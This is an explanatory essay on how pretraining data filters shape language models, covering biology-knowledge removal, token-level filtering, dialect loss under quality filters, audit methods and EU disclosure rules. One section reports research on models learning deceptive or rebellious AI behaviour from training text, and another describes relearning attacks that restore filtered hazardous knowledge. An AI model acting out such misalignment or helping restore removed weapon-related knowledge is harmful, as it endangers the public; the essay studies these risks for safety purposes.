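Some developers filter text to change what a model can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. Another version used a trained classifier in the last stage of pretraining to decide which flagged documents were actually about the unwanted subject.

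The filtered models did much worse on a test of the unwanted knowledge, scoring no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology. In the last stage of pretraining, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, while the version with the classifier removed only 5.0%, so by the classifier's standard nearly half of what the word list removed was harmless. A model can therefore lose a good deal of harmless text on one subject without a visible drop in its scores on the usual benchmarks.

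The filtered models were hard to teach the removed material because they had never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of this kind of text over 10,000 steps, and they were still far more resistant to learning it than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

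However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Filtering had removed knowledge but had not made the models unwilling to help, so a developer who wants refusals has to train for them separately. Unlike filtering, the circuit-breaking methods did make the models worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood both tactics at once.

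### Removing single words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents also discards their harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, so it can treat "virus" differently in a page about flu and one about computers. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

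The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu. Hiding the tokens worked best. With this method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Multiple-choice scores on two medical exams fell to about the level of guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects held up. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering.

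The filtering also held up reasonably well when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing medical knowledge. For the largest models, relearning took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

In a test closer to values, Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then checked whether the models applied this rule to new questions. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Two filters aimed at the same knowledge therefore led to quite different refusals after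 identical later training.

This seems to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which models that had seen less of the unwanted text were harder to correct. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse medical questions just by noticing unfamiliar words. In support of this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. They could learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to refuse one branch of it and answer questions about another. Toxicity is different because insults are often made of familiar words, which the model has to understand in context.

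### Removing text about AI

The research closest to the question of values examines how training text about AI affects models. If web pages and stories often describe AI systems that deceive or rebel, a model might learn to behave that way when someone addresses it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this by training models on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. For one model, a blocklist removed text about AI. Other models received extra machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of their training tokens.

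The model trained without text about AI showed less misaligned behaviour than the unfiltered one, which is good evidence that removing a subject can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced misalignment much more than filtering did. Supplying good examples may be more reliable because, without any examples of AI behaviour, a model's concept of an AI has to come from somewhere else.

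A blocklist can't easily separate a story about a murderous robot from a careful article on AI safety. A developer who removes both may get a better-behaved model with less information about its own risks. Adding text instead of removing it avoids that loss of information.

### Would a quality filter have the same effect?

These experiments show that choosing what to leave out of pretraining can steer a model. But a targeted filter tries to remove almost everything on one subject, while a quality filter removes some text on nearly every subject. For a disputed question, the effect of a quality filter depends on whether pages on one side pass more often than pages on the other:

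`new ratio of A to B = old ratio × (share of A kept / share of B kept)`

Suppose a pool has 600 pages supporting a policy and 400 opposing it, which gives a stance of 0.2. A filter that keeps 10% of each leaves 60 and 40, so the stance is still 0.2 although 90% of the pages are gone. A filter that keeps 10% of the supporting pages and 20% of the opposing ones leaves 60 and 80, and the stance becomes −0.14. This could happen without any political intent if opponents mostly wrote policy reports and supporters mostly wrote forum posts. A targeted filter that removed all 1,000 pages would leave the model no stance to learn.

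The amount of text a filter removes is a poor guide to how much a model changes, if at all. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents in the main part of pretraining and nearly eliminated one kind of knowledge from the model. FineWeb-Edu's filter removed far more text, but its effect on political positions is unknown. The direction of any change can also vary with the filter. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the quality filters raised toxic output while the toxicity filters lowered it.

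A quality filter could still affect a model's values in some of the same ways. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, favours science and technology over entertainment. It may well have removed a larger share of stories about rebellious robots than of technical articles about AI, which could make a model slightly better behaved. Nobody has reported checking this.

Later training handled the missing medicine, but it might not repair these shifts. The refusal experiment worked because the hidden material was almost entirely unfamiliar to the model. A quality filter usually reduces the amount of text expressing a viewpoint or using a way of speaking without removing it all, so the model still learns a little about it, perhaps mostly from outsiders' descriptions. Such a model is more like the ones trained on too little abuse to recognise its subtler forms.

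## How can a curator detect and reduce the losses?

To detect the losses, a curator needs to judge rejected pages as well as kept ones. Nobody seems to have published a thorough audit of this kind for a learned quality filter, with separate results for different groups. But the method is simple, and researchers in other fields already use parts of it.

### Auditing the rejected pages

A curator first needs a copy of the pool from just before the filter ran, with every page's score. The curator then groups the pages by type (such as dialect or subject) and score range, and draws the same number from each combination of the two. Readers who know the material judge whether each page is useful, without seeing its score or the filter's decision. These could be quilters, who can recognize a good quilting page, or native speakers of African American English, who can distinguish it from a company's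 imitation.

Suppose a pool has 1,000,000 pages in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect. The filter keeps 10% of each, and the readers judge 100 pages from each row of this table.

| Group and score | Pages | Useful, out of 100 read | Estimated useful pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, kept | 100,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| Standard, just below the cut-off | 300,000 | 20 | 60,000 |
| Standard, far below | 600,000 | 5 | 30,000 |
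| Dialect, kept | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Dialect, just below the cut-off | 3,000 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Dialect, far below | 6,000 | 10 | 600 |

A group's false rejection rate is the share of its useful pages that the filter removed. For standard English that is 90,000 of 180,000, or 50%, and for the dialect it is 1,800 of 2,700, or 67%. A curator who compared only the keep fractions would have found no difference between the groups.

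The score bands also show where a curator could recover useful pages while adding few poor ones. Restoring the 3,000 dialect pages just below the cut-off would lower the dialect's false rejection rate from 67% to 22% and add only 1,800 poor pages to a corpus of 101,000. Restoring the same band of standard pages would bring back 60,000 useful pages but also 240,000 poor ones.

### How many pages to read

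In this example, 10% of the rejected standard pages and 20% of the rejected dialect pages are useful. The usual formula for the number of pages needed from each group to tell two such rates apart is:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 pages per group. Reading only 50 would give about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

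A simple random sample will rarely contain 200 minority pages. The dialect makes up 1% of the rejected pages in the example, so readers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find 200. Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American English, and at that rate they would have to read nearly 700,000.

A dialect classifier can find candidates much faster, but native speakers confirmed the dialect in fewer than half of the flagged C4 documents they checked. At the rates they found, a curator would have to read between 450 and 870 flagged pages to get 200 real examples. The audit would also miss any dialect pages that the classifier doesn't flag.

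Small audits can be falsely reassuring. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, includes cases where a panel of models rejected a report that a note had left out a fact. A pilot audit of 15 rejections found no case where the supposedly missing fact was elsewhere in the note, but a later audit of 40 put the share at 25%. If 10% of the pages a filter rejects are useful, an audit of 15 has a 21% chance of finding no useful pages.

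The auditor in that study was a language model, and it sometimes reviewed its own earlier verdicts. A curator who uses Llama to audit a filter trained on Llama's ratings would have the same problem, which is a good reason to use human auditors.

*RARE* (2026), which introduces a test of document search, gives an idea of what human readers might find among a filter's rejects. Eight researchers judged equal numbers of accepted and rejected items from two automatic filters. They found that 51 of the 120 items rejected by one filter were acceptable, as were 59 of the 120 rejected by the other. The developers preferred losing good items to keeping flawed ones. That preference suits a test, where each flawed question distorts the score, better than it suits training data, where one poor page among millions does little harm.

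An audit can also help a curator recover wrongly rejected documents. In the literature search for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a language model screened papers and recorded its confidence in each decision. The researchers sampled the rejected papers by confidence and flagged 9 of 60 medium-confidence rejections for review. They then searched the medium-confidence rejections again and recovered 12 relevant papers.

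Readers' judgements may not predict what helps a model, as Li and colleagues found when they chose training data using human ratings. A short training run can serve as a second check. *Olmo 3* describes one that the Allen Institute for AI used to compare data sources. The institute continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from a source and 5 billion of ordinary web text, then compared it with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text alone. A curator could use rejected pages as the source and measure each model's loss on new text by the same group. A rare dialect may not have enough text for this, though the institute also ran smaller versions.

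### Choosing a remedy

Developers have several alternatives to a single cut-off, but hardly any of them have published tests on minority text.

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Published tests on rare or minority text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking for each topic | labelling every page by topic | apparently none by social group |
| Several classifiers | scoring every page several times | apparently none |
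| Lower weight instead of deletion | training on more poor pages | by occupation and region |
| Search for the best mixture | training many small models | by task, not by social group |
| Rewriting rejected pages | running a large model on every page | apparently none on dialect |
| Scoring by measured benefit | training models to measure it | apparently none |

A curator can rank pages within each topic, so that a scorer's tendency to rate science pages higher doesn't determine how much text about fashion is kept. The Allen Institute did this for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, dividing each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers.

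The institute also chose how much of each topic to include. It used models with 1 billion parameters to test this mixture alone, its quality weights alone (which repeat better pages more often), and the two together. The scores below are in bits per byte, which measure how poorly a model predicts correct answers, so lower is better.

| Selection | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
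| Chosen mixture of topics | 1.005 | 0.778 | 0.872 |
| Quality weights | 1.022 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.783 |

Combining the two worked best on all three kinds of task. This fits the earlier WebOrganizer result, in which using classifiers to select pages only within categories produced better models.

However, the institute dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic, which removes the same share from a topic with few bad pages as from one full of spam. Fixed quotas in class-by-class selection have the same weakness. The topic labels are also unreliable. The institute's fast classifier found only 57% of the history and geography pages in a test set, and the pages it misses are ranked against pages on other subjects. Even with correct labels, a dialect page about sport is still ranked against standard English pages about sport.

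Reflection's separate rules for mathematics, code and science have a similar limit: they protect technical pages, but poems, recipes and forum posts in English all go through one pipeline. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the engineers also changed their classifier's training data. They labelled several hundred thousand pages and got the best results when they included extra pages in rare formats. They also tested the classifier on hand-picked difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. A curator could test a filter on good pages in a dialect in the same way.

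### Combining scorers or lowering weights

A curator can also keep a page if any one of several classifiers rates it highly. Nvidia did something similar for its Nemotron-CC corpus, using the highest of each page's ratings. This helps most when the classifiers reject different kinds of pages. In the WebOrganizer data, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 10% of creative writing and DCLM's kept 43%, so keeping every page that either one accepted would save at least 43%. For user reviews, which both classifiers tend to reject, it would save no more than about 11%.

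Dialect looks more like the user reviews, because most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave documents classed as African American English lower scores on average. Adding more classifiers of the same kind may therefore not help much, but it is cheap to try. The Allen Institute spent about $11,300 on rented computers to apply rules and classifiers to its web pages, and quality classifiers took a quarter of the time.

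A developer can also give low-scoring pages a smaller chance of selection instead of deleting them. This method has the best evidence on minority material. When Wettig and colleagues replaced QuRating's strict cut-off with a weighted random draw, florists' pages were kept more often and average test accuracy didn't fall.

How well it works to keep some rejected pages depends on the pool. In the invented audit, keeping a random tenth of all rejected pages would restore a tenth of the lost useful pages, but it would also cut the useful share of the corpus from 90% to about 52%. Giving more weight to pages just below the cut-off would be more efficient.

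Developers have recently used weights mainly to repeat the best pages. In the Allen Institute's tests, increasing a page's weight gradually with its quality worked better than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. Reflection found that repeating better pages more often was about 10% more compute-efficient than treating all the kept pages alike. But both developers gave the lowest-scoring pages a weight of zero, so a useful page among them is no more likely to be kept than under an ordinary filter.

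### Searching for the best mixture

A developer can search for a better mixture of subjects than the one a filter produces. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point to Nvidia's Nemotron-CLIMB, which does this because quality classifiers handle some subjects poorly. The Allen Institute drew on Nemotron-CLIMB for a similar method.

The institute trained models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures, using about five times as many models as there were categories of text. For each task, it then fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its mixture. It searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks, while limiting how often any text could repeat.

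For 24 topics, this means training about 120 models on 3 billion tokens each. One round takes roughly 1/16,000 of the computation needed to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

In a test with larger models, the chosen mixture improved average performance but slightly lowered it on 13 of 54 tasks. It also greatly increased the share of science and software. A search can restore a neglected subject only if including it improves performance on one of the tasks, and a standard set of tasks is unlikely to include loom repair or conversation in African American English. A curator who cares about such material could add a task for it and limit how far performance on that task may fall, so that gains elsewhere can't outweigh the loss.

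### Rewriting rejected pages

If a filter rejects a useful page for its style, a language model could rewrite it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages but didn't train models on the results. They note that earlier projects rewrote only text that had already been filtered.

The Allen Institute got encouraging results from rewriting web mathematics, although it too started from selected pages. It had Qwen3 32B rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of high-scoring pages into 5.6 billion tokens. In short training runs, the rewritten text raised mathematics scores about twice as much as the originals did. Qwen may have added information that wasn't in the originals, so the gain doesn't show how much useful material they contained.

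Rewriting every rejected page would take a lot of compute. FineWeb-Edu's filter rejected about 13.7 trillion tokens. Just reading them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take around 9 × 10²³ operations, more than four fifths of the compute used to pretrain the Olmo 3 model of that size. A developer would have to choose which pages to rewrite, perhaps those just below the cut-off, and that choice could repeat the filter's mistakes.

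Rewriting may destroy the dialect a curator wanted to save. Changing "He be driving" to "He drives regularly" keeps the meaning but removes the grammar that a model would need to learn. A less accurate rewriting model might produce "He is driving", which changes the meaning too. Rewriting also removed the reviewer's voice from the tea review, which was already in standard English. Rewriting therefore suits pages that are valuable for their facts, such as a rambling repair guide. For dialect, personal writing and fiction, keeping the original would be safer, with or without a rewritten copy.

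### Scoring pages by their benefit

The most direct remedy is to score each page by its estimated effect on a model. *DsDm* did this with good results. The outcome depends on what the developer measures, because a page that improves a model on school science may not improve it on Reddit threads.

Reflection used measured benefit to choose between classifiers. For each candidate, its engineers trained a series of models of increasing size and calculated:

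`compute efficiency = computation the old method needs to reach a loss / computation the new one used`

A value of 1.35 means the old method would need 35% more computation to reach the same loss. Reflection treated differences of 5% or less as noise.

Like any average loss, this measure can miss harm to a small group. If African American English made up 0.03% of the test text, even a very large increase of 1 in its loss would raise the average by only 0.0003. The curator would need a separate test set for the group, preferably from known sources such as transcripts, and a limit on the loss to accept on that set.

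### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit a filter only if they can see what it rejected. The Allen Institute made this possible for much of Olmo 3's data by releasing its topic and quality classifiers, its code, the text used in training, and the larger pool from which it selected that text. The pool has 9.67 billion web pages and the training data has 3.15 billion, so researchers can examine the roughly 6.5 billion left out. The pool doesn't include pages that hand-written rules had already removed, so auditing those rules requires going back to the raw crawl.

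Reflection released Beam's weights and described the filtering in detail, including the number of tokens left after each step. But its classifier is in-house and its program for extracting text from web pages is proprietary. The learned filter removed 55% of the remaining English web tokens, and outsiders can't tell which pages they came from.

A developer who can't release the text could still publish how filtering changed the text's composition. Wettig and colleagues suggest that tools like WebOrganizer could make curation more transparent in this way, including for policymakers and users.

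The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the mandatory form requires little information about filtering. The form and its rules appear in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's website still offered this version in August 2026.

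The form has a section on removing illegal content, where developers must give a general description of measures such as word lists and classifiers. According to the form, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as selecting data to make a model more capable, so the section doesn't cover ordinary quality filters.

In another section, developers must list the large public datasets they used and, if they used only part of one, describe their "general approach" to selecting it. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets, so a developer who filters them presumably has to say something about the filtering. One sentence about choosing high-quality pages might be enough, because the form doesn't require developers to disclose the classifier, the trusted set, the keep fraction or any results by group.

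On the form, developers must list the largest 10% of the web domains they crawled themselves, measured by amount of content. Small personal sites are likely to be missing from this list. Developers must also describe regional or demographic characteristics of the data, but only where this information is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide.

The European Commission set these limits deliberately, saying it wanted to protect trade secrets, including the precise way developers curate data. Yet the same notice says the summaries should help companies judge how diverse a model's training data is, so that they can prevent discrimination. A summary that leaves out the filter's effects will be of limited use for that.

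The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The best, for the Swiss model Apertus, got an A for transparency. But the grades measure how well developers completed the form, so a summary can score highly without explaining the developer's quality filter.

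The notice set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement may produce more summaries, but it can't require details beyond those on the form. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) similarly criticises both the EU's rules and a Californian law, arguing that developers can disclose what is in a dataset without revealing the practices and reasons behind it.
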